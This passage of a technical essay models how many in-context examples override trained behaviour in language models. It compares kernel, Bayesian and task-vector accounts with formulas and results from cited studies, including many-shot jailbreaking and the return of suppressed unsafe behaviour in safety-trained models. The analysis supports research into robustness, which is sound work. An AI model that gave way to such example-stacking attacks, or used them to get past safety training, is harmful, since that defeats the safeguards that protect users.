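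The same expression already exists in statistics. Zhao, Qing and Xu (2025), in *BKP*, describe software that estimates probabilities by adding kernel-weighted counts to a prior with mean *p*₀ and strength *r*₀, where *r*₀ corresponds to *c*. For yes-or-no data they often recommend an *r*₀ between 0.01 and 0.1, so that the data dominate. They also offer a calibrated version, in which the examples together count for no more than the typical number of trials behind one observation. With one answer per example, that caps their total weight at 1, so even a hundred examples could not outweigh a prior of strength 50. The override formula therefore assumes that the weights of examples add up without such a cap. Attention gives some reason to accept this assumption, since every example contributes its own term to the softmax total.

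### How heavy the prior is

Ma, Chen and colleagues measured something close to *c* in five recent models in *Variable names provide priors* (2026). They built prediction tasks from physical formulas in which two inputs play different roles, such as the depth and width of a beam. Some examples gave both inputs the same value, so they revealed nothing about the roles. Others followed the formula with the roles exchanged, which contradicted the variable names. The researchers scored each prediction from +1 (following the names) to −1 (following the exchanged roles).

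The median score was 0.89 with five uninformative examples and −0.24 with five contradicting ones, so the contradicting examples slightly outweighed the trained behaviour. When neutral descriptions replaced the names, five contradicting examples brought the score to −0.86, which suggests that knowledge attached to the names had limited the examples' effect.

From these scores the researchers calculated a prior weight, the share of the prediction that comes from prior knowledge. It ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. In the override formula, the prior weight is *c*/(*c* + κ*n*), so with five examples a weight of 0.81 corresponds to *c*/κ = 21 and a weight of 0.04 to *c*/κ = 0.2. The prior weight also varied by task, from 0.17 for one engineering formula to 1.00 for soil shear strength, where the predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted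 them. Therefore, no single value of *c* can describe a model on every request.

A second experiment replaced up to all of its 20 examples with contradicting ones, and the prior weight declined towards 0. With *c*/κ = 21, the formula would still give Gemini 3 Flash a prior weight of about 0.5 with all 20 replaced, so the measured decline looks steeper than a fixed *c* allows. Ma and colleagues attribute the decline to Bayesian updating, in which the examples are evidence about which relation holds.

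Work on written task descriptions offers one reason why *c* might change as examples arrive. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures a description's value as the number of extra examples that would reduce prediction error by the same amount. The paper calculates this value for an ideal predictor on a regression task with five unknown coefficients. A precise description that is certain to apply is worth 106 examples at the start and 103 after the predictor has seen 100. If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to another task, it is worth only 4.7 examples at the start. Its average value rises to 83.5 after 100 examples, because the predictor can usually infer from them whether the description applies.

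The same reasoning holds for trained behaviour if the model treats that behaviour as something that might not apply. Contradicting examples would then contribute to the estimate directly and also reduce *c*, so they would override the trained behaviour after fewer examples than the formula predicts. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, three language models relied less on a description when the examples contradicted it, at least with reasoning enabled.

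### Why override might never come

Averaging probabilities guarantees override eventually, provided that every example shows the behaviour and κ is above zero. That guarantee disappears if we average log-odds. A label shown with certainty has infinite log-odds, so each example needs some finite value ℓ₁ instead. With trained log-odds of ℓ₀, the average is

ℓₙ = ( *c* ℓ₀ + κ*n* ℓ₁ ) / ( *c* + κ*n* )

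As *n* grows, this approaches ℓ₁. If ℓ₁ is below 0, the probability levels off below one half, and more examples don't help.

The hidden-vector model shows how ℓ₁ could be negative even though every example shows the behaviour. The head's output is a weighted average, so a thousand examples cannot push it beyond the longest of their value vectors. The request's own representation *x*, meanwhile, enters the later layers at full strength however long the prompt is. If the log-odds respond linearly to the head's output and the start token contributes nothing, then

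ℓₙ = ℓ₀ + *s* · κ*n* / ( *c* + κ*n* )

where *s* is the most that the examples can add. This is the log-odds average again, with ℓ₁ = ℓ₀ + *s*. For *p*₀ = 0.001, ℓ₀ is −6.9, so override requires *s* to exceed 6.9. The table keeps *c* = 50 and κ = 1.

| Examples | *p* with *s* = 10 | *p* with *s* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
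| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.96 | 0.29 |

With *s* = 10, the model switches at 112 examples. With *s* = 6, it never switches. The two cases are indistinguishable at five examples. This linear version goes beyond Appendix G but is compatible with it, because Anil and colleagues leave the limit *f*∞ open.

The choice between the two averages matters most for strongly suppressed behaviour. Suppose further training lowers the trained log-odds from −6.9 to −12. The probability average barely changes, so override still happens at 50 examples, but with the log-odds average and *s* = 10, override becomes impossible.

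### Fine-tuning as a kernel sum

Kernels can also describe where the trained log-odds come from. For a given input, each weight in the model has some effect on the output, and the list of these effects is the gradient, ∇*f*(*x*). A basic training step on an example *x*ₜ moves the weights along that example's gradient. The output for any other input *x* then changes by approximately

−η χₜ *K*(*x*, *x*ₜ), with *K*(*x*, *x*ₜ) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*ₜ)

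Here η is the step size, and χₜ measures how strongly the training loss calls for a different output. *K* is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the two inputs depend on the weights in similar ways, so that training on one also changes the other. Adding up the steps gives

*f*(trained) ≈ *f*(pretrained) − η Σ χₜ *K*(*x*, *x*ₜ)

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, say that the model's output must change almost linearly with its weights, and the gradients must stay about the same throughout training, for fine-tuning to behave like a kernel method.

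If *f* is the log-odds of a behaviour, this sum can replace ℓ₀ in the log-odds version, though Malladi and colleagues do not make this substitution. A model's answer would then depend on two sets of examples, one from fine-tuning and one from the prompt. Attention averages the prompt's examples, so their effect cannot exceed *s*, whereas the effects of the fine-tuning examples add up. Each new fine-tuning example pushes the log-odds further until the model predicts the desired answer well and χₜ approaches zero. Enough training could in principle produce a behaviour that no prompt can override.

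Malladi and colleagues tested the approximation on RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, using 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. Kernel regression performed comparably to fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks. With 16 examples per label, it scored 88.3% on film reviews, against 89.0% for fine-tuning, but only 56.0% against 80.3% on classifying questions. Eight of the tasks also met the two conditions, at thresholds the researchers chose by hand. One threshold required the linear approximation to recover only half the improvement from fine-tuning.

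Phrasing a task as a missing word to fill in kept the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning to 3 percentage points on tasks where the gap otherwise reached 16. The paper's theorem suggests why. It assumes that the pretrained model, if made wide enough, could already solve the task, so fine-tuning has little to change. That assumption is doubtful where override matters most, because a model that learns to reverse its labels, or to decline requests it would otherwise answer, starts far from the desired behaviour.

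Later work has extended the theory to larger models. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) proves that attention-based fine-tuning converges at a rate linked to the kernel's properties. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty that makes the linear approximation more accurate by keeping the weights close to their starting values. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) checks the kernel regime on LLaMA-3-8B. These results make the sum more credible for modest fine-tuning, but they don't establish it for the long reinforcement-learning runs used to train current assistants.

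There is more direct evidence about what safety training changes. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied three training methods on synthetic data and ran similar analyses on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Safety training made small changes to the layers that process each position separately, and these changes acted mainly on unsafe requests. In the formula, *p*₀ and ℓ₀ should therefore vary with the request. Safety training also made the output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs. If this reduced sensitivity extends to what the examples contribute, it would lower *s* as well as ℓ₀.

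### Five predictions

Anil and colleagues derive a power law for the approach to a limit. The predictions below extend that result using the override formula, and their specific numbers follow from that formula alone. In Appendix G, Anil and colleagues try to explain power laws they had already measured, so agreement with those measurements is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

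1. The approach to certainty is slow. The probability that remains for the trained answer is *c*(1 − *p*₀)/(*c* + κ*n*), so halving it eventually takes twice as many examples. With *c* = 50, κ = 1 and *p*₀ = 0.001, the new behaviour reaches 50% at 50 examples, 90% at 450 and 99% at 4,945. On logarithmic axes, the negative log-likelihood approaches a straight line with a slope of −1. Another appendix of *Many Shot Jailbreaking* fits measured curves with *C*(1 + *n*/*n*꜀)^(−α) + *K*, where *K* is a floor. For probabilities near 1, the override formula has the same form, with *n*꜀ = *c*/κ, α = 1 and no floor. A measured floor that corresponds to a probability below one half would favour the log-odds version.

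2. Training moves the intercept and not the slope. For large *n*, the negative log-likelihood is about *c*(1 − *p*₀)/κ*n*. Raising *c* tenfold lifts the line tenfold and leaves it just as steep. Short prompts can hide this. Between 5 and 50 examples, the average slope is −0.54 with *c* = 50 and −0.28 with *c* = 500, because the second curve hasn't yet reached its straight part. A study with few examples could therefore see training flatten the slope even if the formula were correct.

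3. Dissimilar examples count less. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to κ, so examples with a tenth of the similarity weight have to be ten times as numerous. Testing this requires a measure of similarity that doesn't come from the override results themselves. Otherwise a suitable κ could fit any outcome.

4. Flipped labels count by their weighted share. If a fraction φ of the examples' total weight supports the new behaviour, the probability approaches φ instead of 1, and override takes *c*(1 − 2*p*₀)/κ(2φ − 1) examples, where κ is now the average weight. At φ = 0.75 that is twice as many as at φ = 1, and at φ = 0.5 or below it never happens. Similarity matters more than numbers here: ten close examples with κ = 1 outweigh thirty distant ones with κ = 0.1, for a share of 0.77. The kernel averages labels, however, not rules. For a glowing review, a harsh review labelled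 POS is evidence against the reversed answer, even though it follows the reversed rule. Take a balanced prompt with every label reversed, where reviews of the same tone have κ = 1 and the others 0.1. Override then takes 111 examples instead of 50. If the kernel ignored tone altogether, it would never come.

5. Order and non-example text do not matter. The formula gives the same result in any order and has no term for an instruction or a warning. Such text could have an effect only by changing *p*₀, *c* or the similarity weights, and nothing in the formula predicts by how much. This is the least plausible of the five from the start, given that for Nguyen and colleagues' ideal predictor a single precise description can be worth more than a hundred examples.

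## Examples as evidence about which task or persona applies

The kernel estimate averages the labels in a prompt, whereas in the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the model infers the rule that produced them. Ten reviews with reversed labels are strong evidence that the rule is to reverse labels, and a model that infers this should reverse the next label too, however little the next review resembles the first ten.

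On this account, a model assigns a probability, often called a belief, to each task or persona that might have produced the text. Training sets the initial probabilities (the prior), and the examples in the prompt update them (the posterior).

Suppose there are only two candidates, the usual labelling and the reversed one. Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by the same ratio for each example: the probability of that example under the reversed rule divided by its probability under the usual rule. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition:

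ℓₙ = ℓ₀ + *n*γ

Here ℓ₀ is the prior log-odds of the reversed rule, and γ is the logarithm of the ratio of the shown label's probability under the reversed rule to its probability under the usual one. The model switches to the reversed rule at *n*\* = −ℓ₀/γ examples. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, γ is ln 9, or 2.2. A prior of 0.001 gives ℓ₀ = −6.9, so four examples are enough. Many models need far more, and the fitted versions of this account all slow the updating in some way.

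### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain why a model might learn to do this. In their theory, each pretraining document follows a hidden concept. Biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Predicting the next word requires working out the concept from the text so far, and the same skill works on a prompt that pairs names with nationalities. The prediction is a weighted sum over concepts:

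*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(answer | concept, prompt) · *p*(concept | prompt)

After *n* examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is proportional to exp(*n* · *r*), where *r* is the average log ratio of each example's probability under the wrong concept to its probability under the right one. If *r* is negative, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially with *n*.

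Prompts differ from the documents a model is trained on. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt listing nationalities might, and such jumps can look like evidence for a wrong concept. The main theorem therefore requires each example to carry more information about the concept than the jumps can obscure. Under that condition, the model's most probable answer is the right one given unlimited examples. Longer examples help because their inputs, as well as their answers, are evidence about the concept.

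Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC, a synthetic language with five concepts. Small transformers became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones. They failed to learn from examples when pretraining contained only one concept or when the prompt followed a concept that was absent from pretraining.

This second failure matters for override because Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior of zero, yet real models learn reversed and rotated labels. Either their pretraining text contains similar tasks, or the models can assemble a new task from familiar parts, which Xie and colleagues suggest as a possible extension of the theory.

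Two of their results don't fit the theory. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Going from 12 to 16 layers raised accuracy from 84.6% to 88.7% in one version of the language, although both models predicted pretraining text about equally well. The theory assumes a perfect fit to that text, so model size should matter only through its effect on the fit. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) also cautions that the theorem does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts, although small transformers can come close to exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks.

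### A scaling law from Bayes' rule

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) expressed the account as a curve they could fit to data. Let ρₘ be the prior probability of task *m*, and *P*ₘ the probability of an example of the demonstrated behaviour if task *m* applies.

1. Under task *m*, *n* independent examples have a joint probability of *P*ₘⁿ.
2. Bayes' rule multiplies this by ρₘ and divides by the total over all tasks, which gives the posterior probability of task *m*.
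3. The probability of one more such example is the average of the *P*ₘ, weighted by these posteriors.

The result is

*p*(*n*) = Σ ρₘ *P*ₘ^(*n*+1) / Σ ρₘ *P*ₘ^*n*

The derivation treats all examples as identical. Since real examples vary in how informative they are, Arora and colleagues replace *n* with *Kn*, where *K* is a fitted efficiency coefficient. At *K* = 0.1, ten examples count as one full update.

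With two tasks, labelled + for the behaviour in the examples and − for the alternative, the posterior log-odds are ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + *Kn* ln(*P*₊/*P*₋). This is the earlier straight line, with slope γ = *K* ln(*P*₊/*P*₋). In the film-review example, *K* would have to be 0.063 for the switch to happen at 50 examples instead of 4.

The probability of the behaviour approaches *P*₊ rather than 1. In a two-answer task with *P*₊ below one half, the examples would never override the trained behaviour, even if the model assigned the task probability 1. Training could therefore counteract the examples by lowering the prior ρ₊, the efficiency *K* or the ceiling *P*₊.

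Arora and colleagues fitted the law to small transformers they had trained on GINC. They compared it with a power law, a bounded power law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of *n*. All four fitted the complete curves about equally well, with typical errors of 2.7% to 2.8% of the mean probability. In a harder test, they fitted each law to the first part of a curve and used it to predict the rest. The table averages the errors over five model sizes.

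| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Bounded | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| First 10% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| First 20% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| First 50% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The Bayesian law predicts best from the first 5% of the curve, but the power law does as well from the first 10%. The Bayesian law's advantage at 5% also depends on a simplification. The law as derived has a separate probability for every pair of tasks, and the researchers reduced the number of distinct probabilities by setting many of them equal. Without this simplification, the error from the first 5% is 18.2%, the highest of any version.

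The bounded law is the closest of the three rivals to the override formula, but its poor result at 5% doesn't count against the override formula. The bounded law's exponent and floor had to be estimated from a few early points, while the override formula fixes both. Arora and colleagues also object that the attention model in *Many Shot Jailbreaking* predicts a pure power law, whereas real curves level off at both ends. The objection holds for the model's large-*n* approximation, but the override formula levels off at the trained probability as *n* approaches zero.

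Next, the researchers fine-tuned the small models to favour one of the five concepts. With supervised fine-tuning, the fitted prior moved abruptly to the favoured concept after a certain amount of training, which was greater for larger models. Enough training also lowered the ceilings of the other concepts. Direct preference optimisation lowered even the favoured concept's ceiling, and all four laws fitted worse as this training continued.

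### Instruction tuning in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues then fitted the laws to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. They used two reasoning tests, three personality questionnaires and a set of requests that safety-trained models should refuse. The average errors were 16.0% for the logistic curve, 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.4% for the bounded law and 16.8% for the power law. The logistic curve's small lead over the Bayesian law was statistically significant, but most of the differences were not.

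These averages combine datasets with very different errors. For the 405-billion-weight model, the Bayesian law's error was below 2% on every personality questionnaire but 35% on the requests that the model should refuse. For Gemma 2B, the error on those requests was 121% of the mean probability. A low mean inflates such percentages, but the results still don't support the paper's claim that, "in all cases", the law accurately predicts when suppressed behaviour returns.

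The researchers also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior on the unsafe behaviours, but the posterior still rose towards its maximum as examples accumulated. They conclude that instruction tuning changes only the prior and leaves the model's knowledge of each task intact.

The other fitted parameters complicate this conclusion. On the personality questionnaires, *K* was 0.11 to 0.16 in the base model and 0.03 to 0.07 in the tuned one, while the ceilings rose from 0.53–0.63 to 0.98–1.00. On the requests the model should refuse, *K* rose from 0.015 to 0.035 and the ceiling fell from 0.85 to 0.39. The researchers measured the probability of one fixed opening phrase, and a model could comply in other words, so a ceiling of 0.39 doesn't mean that the model refuses the rest of the time. Still, *K* and the ceilings would have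 stayed about the same if training had changed only the prior, so the comparison shows that examples can overcome a lower prior but not that training changed nothing else.

### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues test the account by changing the prior directly. They use activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. The vector is the average difference between the activations for answers that match a persona and those for answers that don't. Their formula is

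log-odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α) + *am*

where *b* is the trained log-odds, *N* the number of examples, *m* the strength of the steering and *a* its effect per unit. Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so it acts like a change of prior. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point:

*N*\* = ( −(*b* + *am*) / γ )^(1/(1−α))

The exponent α slows the updating. At α = 0, evidence grows in proportion to *N*, as in pure Bayes. At α = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. Bigelow and colleagues derive this slowdown, which Bayes' rule doesn't imply, by assuming that the negative log-likelihood falls as a power law. They then fit α to the data. Their final formula is inconsistent with that assumption, because once the behaviour is probable, the negative log-likelihood falls roughly as exp(−γ*N*^(1−α)), which is eventually faster than any power law.

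The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. "Yes" matched the persona in half the questions, so a general tendency to agree could not be mistaken for the persona. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 0 to 128 examples at 29 steering strengths. They averaged its probabilities over 100 random prompts per setting, then fitted the four parameters to the 725 averages from each dataset.

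On held-out data, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, and the crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, except that the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was 0.91. Llama-3.1-70B switched after only a few examples, and the formula fitted it just as well.

However, the test held out only steering strengths, in groups of two or three neighbouring values, and the data used for fitting included every number of examples. The test therefore shows that the formula can predict how a new steering strength shifts the curve, but not that it can predict the effect of 128 examples from the effect of the first eight. High correlations are also easier to get when most curves run from near 0 to near 1, because any S-shaped formula with its midpoint in the right place will do well.

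The additive pattern has limits too. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50%, even after many examples, whereas the formula predicts answers near 0% or 100%. For personas that the model already favoured, the correlation was 0.87.

In the financial-news task with rotated labels, Bigelow and colleagues steered between the normal and rotated labellings and got a correlation of 0.96. The formula can describe the slower override in this task with either a lower *b* or a smaller γ, but both values are fitted to the curve, so the formula could not have predicted the delay.

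*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for these beliefs inside a model. It describes the model's internal state as a mixture of three persona vectors whose coefficients sum to 1. As statements from one persona accumulated, the state moved towards that persona's vector, and the vector's coefficient reached 0.96 on average. Growing belief in a persona should produce this movement, but the model's true prior over personas is unknown, so the movement can't be compared with the correct Bayesian trajectory.

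### Three curves with the same crossover

To compare the Bayesian curves with the override formula, we make them all start at a probability of 0.001 and cross one half at about 50 examples. This requires *c* = 50 for the kernel, γ = 0.138 for pure Bayes, γ = 0.977 for the version with α = 0.5, and γ = 3.16 for the version with α = 0.8 in the last column.

| Examples | Kernel | Pure Bayes | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
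|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.91 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.98 |

The pure Bayesian curve rises from 10% to 90% between 34 and 66 examples. With α = 0.5 the same rise happens between 23 and 87 examples, and with the kernel between about 6 and 450. A sharp switch would therefore favour a Bayesian curve with a small α.

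A good fit is much weaker evidence when α is left free. Under pure Bayes, the log-odds rise in proportion to *n*, while under the kernel they soon rise with the logarithm of *n*. Raising α towards 1 brings the Bayesian curve closer to the kernel's, and at α = 0.8 the two stay within 0.08 of each other in every row of the table. The fitted value of α is therefore more informative than the quality of the fit.

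The curves also respond differently to training. Lowering the initial probability from 0.1 to one in a million moves the crossover from 40 to only 50 examples with the kernel, from 16 to 100 with pure Bayes, and from 5 to 200 with α = 0.5. Steering helps distinguish the curves because it changes the initial log-odds while the examples stay the same. The large shifts that Bigelow and colleagues measured are hard to reconcile with a kernel whose *c* is fixed, though steering might also change *c*.

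Similarity matters less in the two-rule account. A harsh review labelled POS is as much evidence for the reversed rule as a glowing review labelled NEG, even though the kernel estimate counts that harsh review against reversing a glowing review's label.

The accounts also disagree about mixed labels. Suppose three quarters of the examples follow the reversed rule and the rest follow the usual one, with each example providing equal evidence. Under both pure Bayes and the kernel, this doubles the number of examples needed. But the kernel's probability for the reversed label levels off at 0.75, while pure Bayes becomes certain of the reversed rule and, if that rule has no exceptions, predicts its label every time.

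This last contrast depends on which tasks the model's prior covers. Suppose that, instead of two rules, it covers every rate of reversal between 0 and 1, with a beta distribution of mean *p*₀ and strength *c*. Bayes' rule then gives the override formula with κ = 1, so the kernel curve is also Bayesian, with a different prior. It levels off at 0.75 for the mixed labels because a reversal rate of 75% is now possible under the prior. The theorem by Han and colleagues also links the two accounts, because its Bayesian predictor approaches a kernel average as the examples accumulate. An S-shaped curve is therefore evidence that a model selects among a few fixed rules, but a slow curve is not evidence against Bayesian inference in general.

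The freedom to choose the candidate tasks is also a weakness of the Bayesian account. Without a list of a model's tasks and their priors, researchers can explain many different curves after seeing them. Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference, not that they prove language models are Bayesian learners, since other laws fit equally well.

### Testing for Bayesian consistency

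Some tests avoid the problem by checking a property that every Bayesian predictor must have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the martingale property, which applies to data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin.

Suppose a model is shown 50 coin tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the next one. It then generates 25 more tosses and predicts the one after those. These generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so its prediction must still average 0.7 over many such continuations. If the average drifts, the model's predictions are inconsistent with Bayes' rule under any prior.

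Falck and colleagues ran this test on six models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. They used coin tosses, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short text records of patients' symptoms and diseases. Given 50 observed tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. The models failed more often when they generated 100. On the bell curve numbers, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records.

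As Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 saw more coin tosses, their uncertainty shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires. This resembles the discount in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, although that formula describes evidence about a persona, not a coin.

The failures rule out exact Bayesian inference on these tasks. They are weaker evidence about override, where the model learns from real examples rather than its own output. Small errors can also accumulate over a long generated sequence, so Falck and colleagues kept the sequences short and compared the results with those of a reference Bayesian model. The more recent *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) covers qualitative reasoning as well as numerical problems, and finds that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context.

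Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact inference fails and measure the size of the error. They gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 random symbols and compared the predicted probabilities with those of a Bayesian reference. They measured the gap as the extra bits per symbol needed to encode the data with the model's predictions instead of the reference's. Before scoring, they mixed 1% of uniform guessing into the models' predictions to prevent very large penalties for rare symbols. With two possible symbols, the gap was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter one. With four, it was 0.039 and 0.022.

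The models were also closer to the Bayesian reference than to the plain frequencies of the symbols so far, especially after few symbols. This result supports a kernel average with a prior just as well. When there are two possible symbols, the reference probability is (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1), where *k* is how often the symbol has appeared in *n* draws. This equals the kernel average with prior weight *c* = 1 and *p*₀ = ½, while the plain frequency is the same average with no prior.

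## Examples as a task vector or an implicit weight update

In the last of the three accounts, the model condenses the examples into one internal instruction, such as "give the opposite label", and applies it to whatever request follows. This is compatible with the Bayesian account, since the instruction could be how the model stores its belief about the task. It conflicts with the kernel account because it implies that the individual examples stop mattering once the instruction exists, whereas a kernel estimate is computed from them anew for each request.

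### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) looks for such an instruction by splitting the model's computation into two parts. Its prompts list pairs joined by arrows, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →".

1. They run the model on the examples followed by a dummy request, such as "Plum →", and copy its internal state at the last arrow after a middle layer. This state is the task vector. It can't contain anything about the real request, which isn't in the prompt.
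2. They run the model on the real request alone, "Corn →", and overwrite the state at the arrow in the same layer with the task vector.
3. The remaining layers finish the computation, and the researchers score the answer.

They tested this on 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a capital, using open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. The procedure kept around 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with the full prompt. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10–20%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this comparison to define a task vector as formed if it performs about as well as the examples and better than the request alone.

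The low baseline limits what this result shows about override. A model given only "Corn →" has no strong default response to override, so the vector mostly supplies a missing instruction. Hendel and colleagues came closer to testing a conflict by leaving examples of one task in the prompt and inserting the vector of another. With next-letter examples and an uppercase vector, the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. With past-tense examples and a vector for "-ing" forms, it followed the vector 95% of the time. The later layers mostly followed the vector even though they could still attend to the examples. But both tasks came from examples, and neither was a trained behaviour.

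### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the instruction to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which destroys the rule, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. Heads scored higher the more this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads, out of 448, to get the function vector. As in activation steering, they added this vector to the model's state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

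The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model | Request alone | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test includes only requests that the model answers correctly when given ten intact examples, so a score of 100% would mean that the vector fully replaces them. GPT-J scores well below 100% when given only the vector and the request. It does far better when the prompt also includes shuffled examples, which still show what an answer looks like. The intact examples therefore seem to convey both a task and a format, with the vector carrying more of the task than of the format.

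The vectors also work in text unlike the original prompts. Todd and colleagues took an antonym vector from lists of word pairs and added it while GPT-J was completing ordinary sentences. In one sentence that explicitly called for a synonym, the vector raised the share of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%.

Han and colleagues also used GPT-J, and they reconstructed answers from single heads most successfully in layers 16 to 21. The strongest heads that Todd and colleagues found are mainly in earlier layers, and function vectors lose most of their effect when inserted in late layers. This adds to the suspicion that the heads Han and colleagues studied reflected an answer the model had already computed.

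### Copying heads and function-vector heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives an older explanation, arguing that copying circuits called induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. In kernel terms, these heads have the narrowest possible bandwidth, because only exact matches with earlier text count.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They identified induction heads by their attention on repeated sequences of random tokens, and function-vector heads by Todd and colleagues' method. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures. In the other five, the two top-2% groups overlapped by 5–15%.

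The researchers then disabled heads by fixing their outputs at an average value. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy on ten-example prompts much more than disabling induction heads did, especially in larger models. Heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other, so the researchers repeated the test while leaving the top-scoring heads of the other kind active. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads.

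Part of the disagreement with earlier work comes from the choice of measure. That work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million weights, though the difference shrank as models got larger.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads, because they are selected for their effect on prompts full of examples, though for different tasks. It is still good evidence against exact copying as the main mechanism. It is weaker evidence against a broader similarity kernel, because the strongest function-vector heads in GPT-J also attend mainly to the examples' answers. The two mechanisms may also share an origin. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector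 heads started as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction.

### Attention as a weight update

The condensed instruction could also take the form of a temporary change to the model's weights. Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value by its raw score, makes this exact. If *W*₀ is the table of weights that a layer applies to the query *q* without examples, then

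Σ *v*ᵢ (*k*ᵢ · *q*) = (Σ *v*ᵢ *k*ᵢᵀ) *q* = Δ*W* *q*

*W*₀ *q* + Σ *v*ᵢ (*k*ᵢ · *q*) = (*W*₀ + Δ*W*) *q*

Here *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ is the table of products of each entry of the value with each entry of the key. The query doesn't appear in Δ*W*, so the layer could compute the update before the request arrives and then discard the examples. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses this algebra to describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

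von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, connect the update to gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes weights in small steps that reduce the error. For a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero, one step on the squared error is

Δ*W* = (η/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ *x*ᵢᵀ

where η is the step size. This is the same sum, with the examples' inputs as keys and their answers as values. When the researchers trained a single linear-attention layer on small regression problems, its weights matched this construction after a simple rescaling.

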